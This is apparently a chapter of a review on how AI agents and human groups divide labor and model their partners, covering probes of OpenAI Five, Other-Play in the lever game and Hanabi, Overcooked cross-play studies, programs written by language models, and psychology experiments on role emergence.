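An agent can benefit from a model of its partner even if it cannot direct that partner. The blind agent could not give orders, but it could do more of the work itself when its partner was unreliable. The model is useful when the best action depends on who the partner is. In their first two experiments, Mon-Williams and colleagues found that this dependence varied with the agent's own speed. When they made the agent faster, it tended to learn one way of working for all partners.

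Stable roles with one fixed partner may therefore remove the need for a partner model. In the two-task game, each agent eventually always chooses the same task, and neither needs any information about the other. A cook that has only ever served soup for one partner might not need any either. Two such specialists might coordinate better than two agents that must work out each other's abilities, so a smooth division of labor could be a sign that neither agent is modeling the other.

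### OpenAI Five's predictions

For OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues trained small networks to predict from each hero's memory whether that hero would soon help destroy a given enemy building. Training these probes did not change how the heroes played. In the first game against OG, the predictions for all five heroes sometimes rose before a joint attack. In a few cases, one or two stayed low, and the replay showed those heroes busy elsewhere on the map.

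The predictions also changed as events unfolded. When Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden attacked a tower, their predictions rose, then fell to zero as OG's heroes chased them away. Computer-controlled creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later.

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, explain how the predictors learned to look so far ahead. If an event was $T$ steps away, the correct output was

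$$y=\gamma^{T},\qquad \gamma=1-\tfrac{1}{900}.$$

The network acted 7.5 times per second, so the correct output was about 0.78 for an attack 30 seconds away and 0.47 for one 90 seconds away. Training used slices of the game only 34 seconds long. If the event had not happened by the end of a slice, the training target was the predictor's own output at that point, discounted for the time until then.

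Raiman and colleagues tested the predictors on 1,000 self-play games and found that longer training of OpenAI Five made earlier predictions possible. They report evidence that OpenAI Five planned 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the first game against OG, for example, the predictions pointed to towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them.

"Planned" may be too strong, because the same method also predicted when the enemy would destroy one of the team's own buildings, which OpenAI Five hadn't planned. A predictor can succeed just because the network recognizes situations that usually lead to an attack, as an experienced spectator would.

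The predictions are even weaker evidence that the heroes modeled one another, because each prediction came from one hero's memory and concerned only that hero. When all five predictions rose together, the heroes were probably about to do the same thing, but this doesn't show that any hero's memory contained information about what another would do.

Even a correct forecast of a teammate's action would have been weaker evidence of knowledge about that teammate in this team than in most others, because the five heroes' networks had the same weights and nearly the same observations. Each network could usually have predicted a teammate's action by working out what it would do in the same position, without having learned anything from watching the teammate. This method fails with a stranger that has different habits or makes different mistakes, so an agent has to base its prediction on the stranger's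 past actions, as Mon-Williams and colleagues' agent apparently did.

### Is the information used?

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. Mon-Williams and colleagues' single-partner agent may not have used the information it held about its partners. It had no reason to learn about different partners, but its memory contained information about their speeds, perhaps because it kept track of work that faster partners finished sooner.

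To find out whether an agent uses information, researchers have to change or remove it and see whether the agent behaves differently. They also have to let the game continue, because one changed action can affect everything both agents do next.

In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on pairs of agents with separate networks. The agents moved on opposite sides of a barrier, and both earned a reward only if they reached their target spots within two steps of each other. The spots moved from trial to trial, so the agents could not succeed just by learning a fixed rhythm. When the researchers removed the partner's position from the agents' observations, the pairs succeeded much less often, but the change made no difference when each agent could earn its reward alone. Mice on a similar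 task also coordinated less well when an opaque divider hid their partner.

Jiang and colleagues then examined individual units in the agents' networks. Some units were most active when an agent should wait because it was near its target but its partner was far away. Others were most active when both agents were near and should go ahead. Removing the "wait" units made agents act too early and miss more often. Removing the "go ahead" units reduced the number of attempts by 73 percent. Removing the same number of random units had little effect.

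This is good evidence that the agents used information about their partners. But that information was only each partner's current position, so the experiment doesn't show that the agents knew anything about a particular partner's abilities.

Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, studied activity shared by two interacting agents' networks. When they disrupted the parts of the networks that contributed to it, the agents' social actions dropped substantially. But shared activity can affect behavior without being a model of the partner, since both networks may be responding to the same events.

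Researchers can also train a network to estimate particular facts, then overwrite its estimates. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents estimated facts such as position, orientation and strategy and based their actions on these estimates. Changing an estimate affected their behavior in ways that fitted its meaning. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) used similar changes to identify which agents had learned to attack and which to defend. Because the training in both studies required agents to make these estimates, the results show that agents can use such information, but not that a team reward alone would lead them to acquire it.

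In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a more recent Overcooked agent with many partners in many kitchens and also had it predict the next state of the game. The agent knows its own action, so much of what it has to predict is the partner's action. The researchers could use the trained agent's internal activity to identify a partner's skill level and to predict an AI partner's next movement well above chance. Agents trained without the prediction task did worse with partners from other training runs. Learning to predict therefore helped, but the same caution applies, because the benefit may have come partly from a better grasp of how the kitchen works.

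None of these experiments changed what an agent had learned about one partner's abilities during an episode. Mon-Williams and colleagues propose a similar test, in which an agent starts with its memory from an earlier episode, to see whether it adapts faster to the same partner. Giving it a memory of a different partner would reveal more. If the agent then kept a slow server serving until it had seen enough to reassign that partner, it would clearly be using what it remembered.

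### Prompts to think about teammates

Researchers can ask language-model agents to think about their teammates. In the guessing game in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, each of ten agents proposes a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many teammates they have. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the total is 20 too low and all ten agents raise their guesses by 5, the next total is 30 too high. The group does better if some agents change their guesses while others keep theirs the same.

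The study ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. The second added a persona with a name, an occupation and personality traits, and the third also added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. Personas made the members of a group differ more consistently, and the instruction increased these differences. The agents' current guesses reliably helped predict how far off the group's next total would be only when the agents had received that instruction.

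However, the success rate did not differ significantly between the three conditions. In a further analysis, the instruction appeared to help indirectly by making the agents' contributions more complementary, but this effect was just short of statistically significant ($p=0.053$).

The researchers gave the agents different personas, so the experiment doesn't show identical agents developing roles from nothing. The agents also can't have modeled any particular teammate, because they never saw what a teammate did. They could only reason about what agents in their position would generally do, which is similar to the shortcut available to copies of the same network.

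Thinking about teammates can also contribute to endless loops of reasoning, as it sometimes did in agents based on the reasoning model Qwen3. For example, suppose both agents in the two-task game usually take task A. If one of them expects this and switches to B, they divide the tasks. If both switch, they collide again, and if both think one step further, they both return to A. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) therefore studies whether partners need to align how deeply they reason about each other.

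*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) examined pairs of language-model agents on tasks in a shared environment. It separated reacting to what a partner is visibly doing from anticipating what the partner will do, and found that the agents had shallow models of their partners. They still took on different roles, so they apparently didn't need detailed knowledge of each other to specialize.

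## Tests with unfamiliar partners

A cook that has only ever served soup may be of little use to a partner that does the same. Self-play doesn't reveal this problem because agents keep the teammates they trained with. Researchers test for it with *cross-play*, in which they put agents from separate training runs on the same team and compare the score with that of the original teams. The goal is *zero-shot coordination*, which means working well with a new partner without practicing together first.

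### Roles assigned by chance

When identical learners break their symmetry, chance decides who gets which job, and it can decide differently in every training run. Suppose a team has $N$ seats and $N$ equally important roles, and each run assigns the roles to the seats at random. We then build a new team by taking the first agent from one run, the second from another, and so on. Each agent is equally likely to have any of the roles, whatever the others have. There are $N^N$ possible combinations, and $N!$ of them include every role, so the new team covers all the roles with probability

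$$\frac{N!}{N^N}.$$

If a team needs one agent in each role, and each agent is equally likely to have learned any of the roles, the chance that a randomly assembled team fills them all is 50 percent for two agents, 22 percent for three and 3.8 percent for five. Replacing one member of a trained team is less risky, but in a team of five the newcomer has only a 20 percent chance of having the missing role.

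The calculation only illustrates an idealized case. Real roles are rarely equal, training may favor one assignment over another, and agents can often do more than one job. A team can also succeed with a role missing. The mixed team of five would cover 3.4 roles on average, which may be enough if the task doesn't require the rest.

Agents from different training runs can work together if their roles depend on a feature that everyone can see and that makes one assignment better than the others. If one hero can heal and the rest can only fight, every run will probably learn that the healer should stay near its teammates. Agents from different runs are then compatible because each does what its hero is good at. A visible difference alone is not enough, because two runs could both assign roles by starting position but have the cook on the left handle the onions in one run and the dishes in the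 other.

In April 2019, OpenAI let people play on the same team as its OpenAI Five bots and was surprised by how well this worked, because the bots had trained only with copies of themselves. Visible roles might explain this success, since a person and a bot can both see which heroes are supports. But Carroll and colleagues point out that such teams may also do well because of the AI's individual skill. We can't tell from the success alone which explanation is right.

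### Ad hoc teamwork

The general problem of joining unfamiliar teammates is known as *ad hoc teamwork*. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged other researchers to build an agent that could do it. One of their examples is a pick-up soccer game among people who have never met and may not speak the same language. A good player watches the others and adjusts, and a robot should do the same, for example by noticing that the team has no goalkeeper and taking over that role.

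To compare how well two agents work with unfamiliar teammates, Stone and colleagues propose drawing a team from a pool of possible teammates, checking that it can do the task, and removing one member at random. Each agent takes that member's place in turn. After many repetitions with different teams and tasks, the agent with the higher total score is the better teammate. Nobody can reprogram the other members to suit the newcomer, which may have to work with teammates that are slow, badly informed or unaware that they are on a team.

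A newcomer can also help by giving its teammates information. Stone and colleagues describe a teacher and a learner who take turns choosing among three slot machines. The teacher knows each machine's average payout. The learner starts out knowing nothing about the payouts and cannot use the best machine, and it always picks whichever of the other two has paid more so far. The teacher would earn most right away by using the best machine, but using a worse one may be worthwhile because it shows the learner what that machine pays.

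Zero-shot coordination is a narrower problem than ad hoc teamwork. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain that ad hoc agents usually learn about their teammates during play, while a zero-shot agent may not have time to do so but can assume that its partner was also designed to work with strangers.

A low score with an unfamiliar partner can have causes other than a clash. The table lists four patterns and the most likely cause of each.

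| Pattern of scores | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| High with its own partner, low with equally skilled strangers | The partners have different roles or other conventions |
| Low even with its own partner | The agent has not learned the task |
| High with skilled strangers, low with beginners | The agent cannot make up for a weak partner |
| High in the training kitchen, low in a new one with the same partner | The agent cannot handle the new layout |

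### The lever game

Hu and colleagues use a simple game to show how self-play fails. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, both receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers look alike and give a reward of 1, while the tenth gives 0.9.

Agents that train together will settle on one of the nine levers with a reward of 1, because the tenth lever's reward is only 0.9. Which of the nine they choose is random, so two agents from separate runs choose the same lever with probability 1/9, and their average score is $1/9 \approx 0.11$. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, but agents trained through self-play never choose it.

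*Other-Play* changes the training objective so that agents cannot rely on arbitrary choices. It requires a list of the game's *symmetries*, which are ways to rename the states, observations and actions without changing how the game works. In the lever game, swapping any of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. Swapping one of them with the tenth is not, because the payoff would change. If $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, and $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$ is the score of two agents with policies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$, Other-Play looks for the policies that maximize

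$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big)\right].$$

An agent trains with a partner whose policy has been randomly renamed. In practice, each agent gets its own random renaming at the start of every training game, and training is otherwise the same as self-play.

To find Other-Play's choice in the lever game, suppose each agent chooses the tenth lever with probability $p$ and one of the other nine with probability $1-p$. They both choose the tenth lever with probability $p^2$. They both choose from the nine with probability $(1-p)^2$, but after the random renaming these choices match only one time in nine. The average score is therefore

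$$0.9\,p^2+\frac{(1-p)^2}{9}.$$

Plotted against $p$, this score is a curve that opens upward, so it is highest at one of the ends. The score is about 0.11 at $p=0$ and 0.9 at $p=1$, so Other-Play always chooses the tenth lever. It gives up 0.1 points with a familiar partner but gains 0.79 with a stranger that reasons the same way. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, agents trained with Other-Play all chose this lever, while self-play agents from different runs failed to coordinate.

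Hu and colleagues also prove that if one partner uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too. The proof assumes that interchangeable options have no labels that both partners would recognize. People often do have such labels, so two friends who lose each other in a city may both go to its most famous landmark.

Other-Play doesn't solve every role clash. In the two-task game, the team scores only if its members choose different tasks. Tasks A and B are interchangeable, so neither stands out the way the tenth lever does. Random renaming makes the partner equally likely to take either one, so an agent earns 0.5 on average whatever it does. To do better, the agents would need a visible difference between them or several rounds to react to each other.

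### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players build five stacks of cards, one for each color, for up to 25 points. Players see each other's cards but not their own. On a turn, a player can give a hint that identifies all of another player's cards of one color or number. The game ends after three wrongly played cards. All players have the same job, so unfamiliar partners disagree about what a hint means rather than about who does what.

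Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods. Two of the methods also trained agents to predict whether their own cards were ready to play or safe to discard.

| Training method | Score with its own partner | Score with partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

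All the agents had clearly learned the game, so the low score of 2.52 is due to clashing conventions. One agent hinted a certain color to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play prevents agents from giving any one color a special meaning by shuffling the colors separately for each player. But some arbitrary conventions can still form. One agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", which still works after the colors are shuffled.

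Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45 percent of games with the Other-Play agent and in 85 percent with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent's team scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks.

This self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents from other runs of the same method, so a high cross-play score didn't mean that it could work with people. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger difference for agents whose training rewarded them for keeping their choices varied. These agents averaged 24.43 points with partners from other runs, nearly a perfect score. They averaged only 11.64 with human-like bots trained on records of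 human games, from *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025), and 4.41 with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows a written set of conventions popular among human players. Separate runs of one method can evidently settle on the same conventions even if nobody else uses them.

### Cooks with human partners

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues tested agents with human partners in their five Overcooked kitchens. They trained some agents by self-play, some in small populations that learned together, and some with a model of a human player. The model was a network that had learned to copy people's moves from about eight recorded games per kitchen. Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with one of the three kinds of agent. Agents trained with the human model earned significantly more than the other two kinds. They were ahead in three kitchens and about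 level with the best alternative in the other two.

Some of the failures occurred because the agents and people followed different conventions. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop that works well if both cooks walk clockwise or both walk counterclockwise. The self-play agents usually expected only one direction for each part of the task, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The agents trained with the human model were more flexible and tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions to the pots.

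Another example, from Asymmetric Advantages, comes closer to a role clash. The self-play agents used only the upper of the two pots, while people used both. An agent might therefore wait for its partner to deliver a soup from the upper pot while the partner was busy filling the lower one. The agent had learned its own part of the work but relied on its partner to do the rest in one particular way.

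Human partners are also slower and make more mistakes, which could lower the score without any clash of conventions. To examine this, Carroll and colleagues trained a second human model as a test partner and compared the self-play agents with an agent that had trained with that partner. The self-play agents scored far lower with the same partner, so its lack of skill can't explain the whole drop. However, the agent that had trained with the partner may have learned to compensate for its mistakes as well as to follow its conventions.

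The differences were smaller with real people than with the test model, probably because people adapted to the agents. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agents always took the same route to the serving counter, even when a person stood in the way. People learned to step aside, which the test model could not do.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the human model with a varied group of artificial partners. Their method, *Fictitious Co-Play*, first trains 32 agents separately by self-play and saves three versions of each: one from before training, one from when it earned half its final reward, and one from the end of training. It then trains a new agent with all 96 versions as partners. These partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to do all the adapting.

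Separate runs give the agent practice with different conventions, such as walking clockwise or counterclockwise, and the saved versions add different levels of skill. To find out how much the variety in skill mattered, Strouse and colleagues trained another agent with only the final versions. The table compares the average number of soups per episode.

| Test partner | All saved versions | Final versions only |
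|---|---|---|
| Model of a human player | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Other self-play agents at various stages of training | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

An untrained agent has no role or convention to clash with, so the score of 1.0 means the trained agent failed to make up for a weak partner. Training with partners from four runs, including their earlier saved versions, led to 8.4 soups with the human model, almost twice as many as training with partners from 32 runs without the earlier versions. In these kitchens, practice with partners of different skill apparently mattered more than practice with many different conventions.

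Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than those with agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a human model. After every two games, participants said which partner they preferred. They preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others, although its advantage over the agent trained with a human model was only just statistically significant ($p=0.047$).

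The new agent also used both pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favored one. Some participants liked partners that took a fixed role. One wrote that a partner sometimes stuck to one job, such as filling the pot, and left the plates and deliveries to the participant. This seemed to the participant to be the most efficient way to work. A fixed role doesn't have to cause a clash if the person can recognize it and do the other job.

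The original kitchens test only a few kinds of clash. According to *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), all five have a single recipe, so an agent is uncertain only about where its partner will go. Kitchens with tomatoes are harder. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person wanted to make tomato soup, but a Fictitious Co-Play agent spoiled it by adding onions. The agent could cook, but it had probably never trained with a partner that avoided onions, because its training partners had all learned to get as much reward as possible.

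More variety in training partners helps only if it includes the kinds of partner the agent will meet. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) trained ten agents with each method and tested them with partners produced in four ways. The performance of agents from Fictitious Co-Play and population training depended on how their training partners had been made. This was not true of agents trained with partners that had human-like mental limits, but they did no better than the other two kinds with partners that were new to both.

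### New kitchens

The agents in these early studies trained and played in the same kitchens. Carroll and colleagues suspected that an agent trained on many layouts would have to learn more general ways to coordinate, and that self-play agents might then work better with people. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) tested this idea with a program that could generate about $10^{17}$ kitchens. A single agent trained by self-play across these kitchens did better in cross-play than agents trained with varied partners. It also scored higher than population-trained agents in tests with people.

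*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) used 6,000 generated kitchens and tested its agents in five new ones with a model of a human player. Its method of choosing training kitchens outperformed the alternatives in all five. Practice in many kitchens therefore helps agents work with new partners as well as in new kitchens, perhaps because a habit such as always using the upper pot is no longer reliable.

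But an agent can still develop private conventions. The 2026 study in which Zhang and colleagues varied both partners and kitchens also included a simpler game that separates the effect of a new partner from that of a new layout. Two agents must reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents that had trained with the goals in fixed places failed when the goals moved, even with a familiar partner, so their problem was the new layout. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions did well when the goals moved but earned less with an unfamiliar partner, which suggests that the partners disagreed about which goal to choose.

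The self-play agents earned about half as much reward as agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' method when both the partner and the goal positions were new. That method adds the prediction task to Fictitious Co-Play and trains both the partners and the new agent in many environments.

Conventions differed between runs in Overcooked too. Zhang and colleagues placed their self-play agents in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, holding an onion. Although all of the agents had trained in many kitchens, some preferred to go up and around clockwise, while others preferred to go right and around counterclockwise.

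The new method did better on average than the others in cross-play in the five original kitchens, even though Zhang and colleagues' agents had never seen them. The agents with varied partners but no varied kitchens had trained there. In 100 further kitchens that were new to all the agents, those trained in a single kitchen failed. They failed because they couldn't handle new layouts, so we can't tell from this result whether their roles would have clashed with a partner's.

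Zhang and colleagues also tested their agents with 73 people in two kitchens. The agents scored higher than those from five other methods, and participants rated them as more adaptable and less frustrating. In one example from tests with artificial partners, an agent carrying an onion preferred the nearest pot when its partner was skilled, because the partner could be expected to help fill the other pot. When the partner was less skilled, the agent preferred the other pot, where the onion would complete a soup.

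A score alone doesn't show whether people and agents clashed, because it also depends on how well the people play. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) therefore counted collisions per delivered soup in games with 40 people and asked them how fluent the teamwork felt. Counting how often both cooks fetched a dish for the same soup would detect role clashes even more directly.

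### Tasks with few clashes

In some tasks, agents from separate runs work together almost as well as the original teams. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) paired driving agents from five separate runs and found that they succeeded about as often with one another as with copies of themselves. Driving agents may develop few private conventions because the road layout already suggests where each car should go.

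Agents trained by different methods can also work well together in StarCraft battles. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) tested two value-decomposition methods in battles of ten units against eleven. They scored 19.87 and 19.88 with their own teammates, and 18.98 when mixed. On most other tasks, mixing methods lowered scores much more. In a similar battle, ROMA's marines took roles that depended on their position and health. If other methods also use these visible features, their agents should be easier to combine, though the 2024 study didn't test this explanation.

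Learned communication may also cause problems with unfamiliar partners. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested teams of four agents taken from different training runs. Performance fell only a little for agents that never communicated, but much more for agents that had invented their own messages. The researchers could not tell whether these agents misunderstood one another's messages, expected different behavior, or both.

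### Partners programmed by language models

*OvercookedV2* (2025) introduced harder kitchens with several recipes and a limited view. In some, one cook has to wait for the other to demonstrate which recipe to make, and in others the partners have to agree on a convention while they play. Chirra and colleagues used these kitchens to test programs written by language models.

They gave each model up to two hours to write and improve a program that plays the game. They told the model to make its program work with programs written independently by others, but it could test the program only with copies of itself. Each run began with a differently worded prompt and had no access to the other runs. The finished programs played without help from the language model.

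The table compares two of the models with older methods in three of the six kitchens. The first number in each cell is the average score with the agent's own partner, and the second is the score with partners from other runs.

| Method | Demo Cook, simple | Grounded Coordination, simple | Test-Time, wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 172 / 36 | 154 / −55 | 194 / −30 |
| Other-Play | 149 / 47 | 122 / 4 | 175 / −11 |
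| Fictitious Co-Play | 22 / 1 | 64 / 46 | 95 / 23 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 198 / 191 | 138 / 137 | 214 / 177 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 / 196 | 134 / 134 | 231 / 218 |

Self-play and Other-Play agents did well with their own partners and badly with unfamiliar ones, so they had learned the task but used conventions that the new partners didn't share. Fictitious Co-Play scored only 22 in Demo Cook even with its own partner, which means it had barely learned to serve the right soup. The language models' programs lost few points with unfamiliar partners in most kitchens, though GPT-6 Astra's lost 37 in the wide Test-Time kitchen.

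Programs written by different models also worked well together, and the combination of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best. Chirra and colleagues found programs that took complementary roles, signaled which convention they intended to use, and changed their behavior if the partner did not follow it. These programs could resolve a clash during the game, so they did not need to start in the right role.

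Memorization is unlikely to explain all of the models' success, though they may have memorized something about the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, and none of the models could reproduce a layout exactly. Programs written for two newly designed kitchens also worked well with programs from other runs and other models. In these kitchens, ordinary self-play agents scored 90 and 80 with their own partners, but only 31 and 36 with unfamiliar ones.

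General knowledge is a more likely source of agreement. Language models have learned from similar human texts, so they may choose the same obvious solution, as friends do when they choose a famous meeting place. Other-Play is designed not to use such shared knowledge.

The results also depended on the instructions. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest possible score with the program's own copies, more capable models scored higher, but their scores fell more when they played with strangers. Greater ability can therefore make private conventions more effective. More capable models did better with strangers when that was the goal they were given.

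Partners can also agree on conventions in advance without practicing together. Chirra and colleagues gave the models a written description of the conventions that the Will-Hanabi bot follows. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 then averaged 20.25 points with the bot, compared with 14.87 without the description. Two copies of the bot average 21.05. Chirra and colleagues also trained neural networks by self-play while encouraging them to copy the programs' moves. These networks averaged up to 21.97 with the bot and about 24 with partners from other training runs. The results show that the programs can follow human conventions, but the tests used only bots, so they don't show whether people would find the programs good partners.

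Language models can also help an agent work out during a game what type of partner it has. In *ReCollab* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025), a language model assigned unfamiliar Overcooked partners to types based on short records of their behavior. The agent consistently adapted better when the language model was given similar examples for comparison.

Agents that can talk could ask a stranger which job it will do. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) treats such conversations as a test of ad hoc teamwork, because the agents have no joint training and no agreed way to communicate. But talking doesn't guarantee that agents will respect each other's roles. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of language-model agents solved puzzles in which members had different information, ways to communicate and permitted actions. Some teams never established a shared code. Even agents with an explicit description of their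 teammates' limitations sometimes sent messages that the intended teammate could not receive.

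## Studies of people and social insects

People also take on different jobs without anyone assigning them. Psychologists have studied how this happens in simple games, usually among players who cannot talk to one another. Goldstone, Andrade-Lotero and colleagues (2024) describe three such games in *The Emergence of Specialized Roles Within Groups*. They suggest that roles emerge when each person pursues a shared goal by complementing what they expect the others to do. However, simpler rules can explain much of what players did in at least one of these games.

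### Searching for a unicorn

In *Self-organized division of cognitive labor* (Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone, 2021), 45 pairs of students searched a grid of 64 tiles for 60 rounds. In about half of the rounds, a computer hid a unicorn under one of the tiles. Both players uncovered tiles at the same time and had to decide whether there was a unicorn. Each player saw only what was under the tiles they uncovered themselves, but a tile changed color if both had uncovered it. Each player could also see the other's guess.

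A player gained 32 points for a correct guess and lost 64 for a wrong one. Both players also lost a point for every tile that both had uncovered. If both search the whole grid, they guess correctly but score only $32-64=-32$ each. If each searches a different half and trusts the other's guess, they score 32 each. The reward is almost shared, since the players' scores differ only if their final guesses do. The points were worth no money, and the students received course credit for taking part.

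The researchers measured how well each pair divided the grid:

$$\frac{\text{tiles uncovered by at least one player}-\text{tiles uncovered by both}}{64}.$$

They used only rounds without a unicorn, because finding it ended the search early. The average rose from 0.36 in the first round to 0.74 in the last, and 26 of the 45 pairs (58 percent) found an efficient split. None of these pairs settled on their split before round 11, and most did around round 20. Each player then kept the same part of the grid from round to round.

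Successful pairs used only four splits: left and right, top and bottom, inside and outside, and one player searching everything while the other searched nothing. The last split earned full points and a perfect 1 on the measure, because uncovering tiles carried no penalty. The measure therefore can't distinguish a fair division of labor from one player doing all the work.

No player searched exactly the left or right half in the first round. Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone infer that players found the splits with two simple rules, one of which is to repeat what worked and otherwise change. After a high score, players searched nearly the same tiles again 79 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent after a moderate score and 25 percent after a low one.

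The second rule uses the overlap, meaning the tiles that both players uncovered. A player who has already searched roughly one half of the grid tends to stick to it. If the overlap also resembles that half, the other player tends to move to the opposite one. In one pair, the overlap in round 23 resembled the right half, and one player stayed there while the other switched to searching the whole left half. Pairs with a lot of overlap divided the grid best when one player was stubborn and the other flexible.

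The researchers built both rules into a model of how a player chooses where to search next. The options are the eight regions that make up the four splits, plus a random search. The chance of choosing option $k$ is its attraction $a_k$ divided by the sum of all the attractions. With the values that best fitted the students' choices, the attraction is roughly

$$a_k=b_k+40\,W_k+0.5\,F_k.$$

Here $b_k$ is the option's basic appeal, and the appeals add up to 1. $W_k$ is 1 if the player searched region $k$ last time and scored well, and $F_k$ is 1 if the player's own tiles and the overlap point clearly to region $k$. Each is 0 otherwise. The left half has a basic appeal of only 0.003, so a player with no other reason to choose it does so 0.3 percent of the time. If the tiles point to it, the chance rises to $0.503/1.5$, or about 34 percent. If the player searched it last time and scored well,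 the chance is about 98 percent.

The model fitted the students' choices significantly better with the second rule than without it. The exact weights are less certain, because the fitting method did not reliably recover known values when the researchers tested it on simulated players. The model uses only the last round's score, the player's own tiles and the overlap, which is a trace of the partner's work, so it does not represent what a particular partner is like. The students may still have formed beliefs about their partners, but the researchers did not test a model with such beliefs.

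Seeing a partner's choices can speed up the division of labor. In *Two Trackers Are Better than One*, pairs tracked moving objects together. Pairs that saw both their scores and each other's selections soon stopped choosing the same objects. Pairs that saw only the scores or only the selections did so more gradually, but by the end the groups differed little.

### Reacting and holding still

*Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation* (Roberts and Goldstone, 2011) describes a number game in which players could succeed only as a group. Their numbers had to add up to a hidden target, as in the guessing game that language-model agents played in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, but in half of the games the group learned exactly how far off its total was. The 106 students, in 18 groups of 2 to 17, received course credit and knew that they would finish the experiment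 sooner if they coordinated quickly.

Players don't need roles if they learn the size of the error. If a group of ten is 20 too low, everyone can add 2. But members of large groups never did this, even when the error divided evenly among them. With exact feedback, groups of two or three needed 4.3 rounds on average, while groups of ten or more needed 11.1.

In the large groups, people became more consistent from round to round. Some kept adjusting their numbers while others changed them little or not at all. In the small groups, members became more alike over time. Large groups whose members differed more in how strongly they reacted finished faster. But only four groups had ten or more members, and Roberts and Goldstone did not assign these roles, so this is weak evidence that the roles made the groups faster.

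Many members of large groups said afterward that they had stopped reacting near the target because they assumed someone else would. In every large group, at least one person moved in the opposite direction to cancel an expected overreaction. According to the researchers' analysis, the groups would have been faster without this correction. Expecting others to act can therefore help a group if it leads some members to hold still, but it can also lead people to correct for overreactions that don't happen.

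### Knowing who knows what

Players in the unicorn game didn't know which person in the room was their partner. People who work together for longer can learn what each colleague is good at. In the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term *transactive memory* for a group's shared knowledge of who knows what. If one member of a couple remembers the bills and the other remembers the birthdays, each has less to remember but must know what to ask the other. Knowing what the other remembers is a partner model in the sense used earlier, and it loses much of its value if the partner leaves.

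Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, tested whether such knowledge helps. They trained students, either alone or in groups of three, to assemble a radio. A week later, all the students worked in groups of three, and those who had trained together kept the same partners. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes. Their members also tended to remember different parts of the task, coordinated more smoothly and trusted one another's knowledge more.

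Moreland, Argote and Krishnan later tested whether training together had taught students how to work in any group, by training some students in one group and testing them in another. These students did about as badly as those who had trained alone, so the advantage of group training seems to have depended almost entirely on working with the same partners. General skill still mattered, because students in every condition had to learn how to build the radio.

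Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, found a similar pattern among heart surgeons in Pennsylvania, many of whom operated at more than one hospital. When a surgeon had recently done more operations at a hospital, the surgeon's patients there were less likely to die, after adjusting for how ill they were. Recent operations at other hospitals made no significant difference. This suggests that practice improves more than a surgeon's general skill, which should carry over from one hospital to another.

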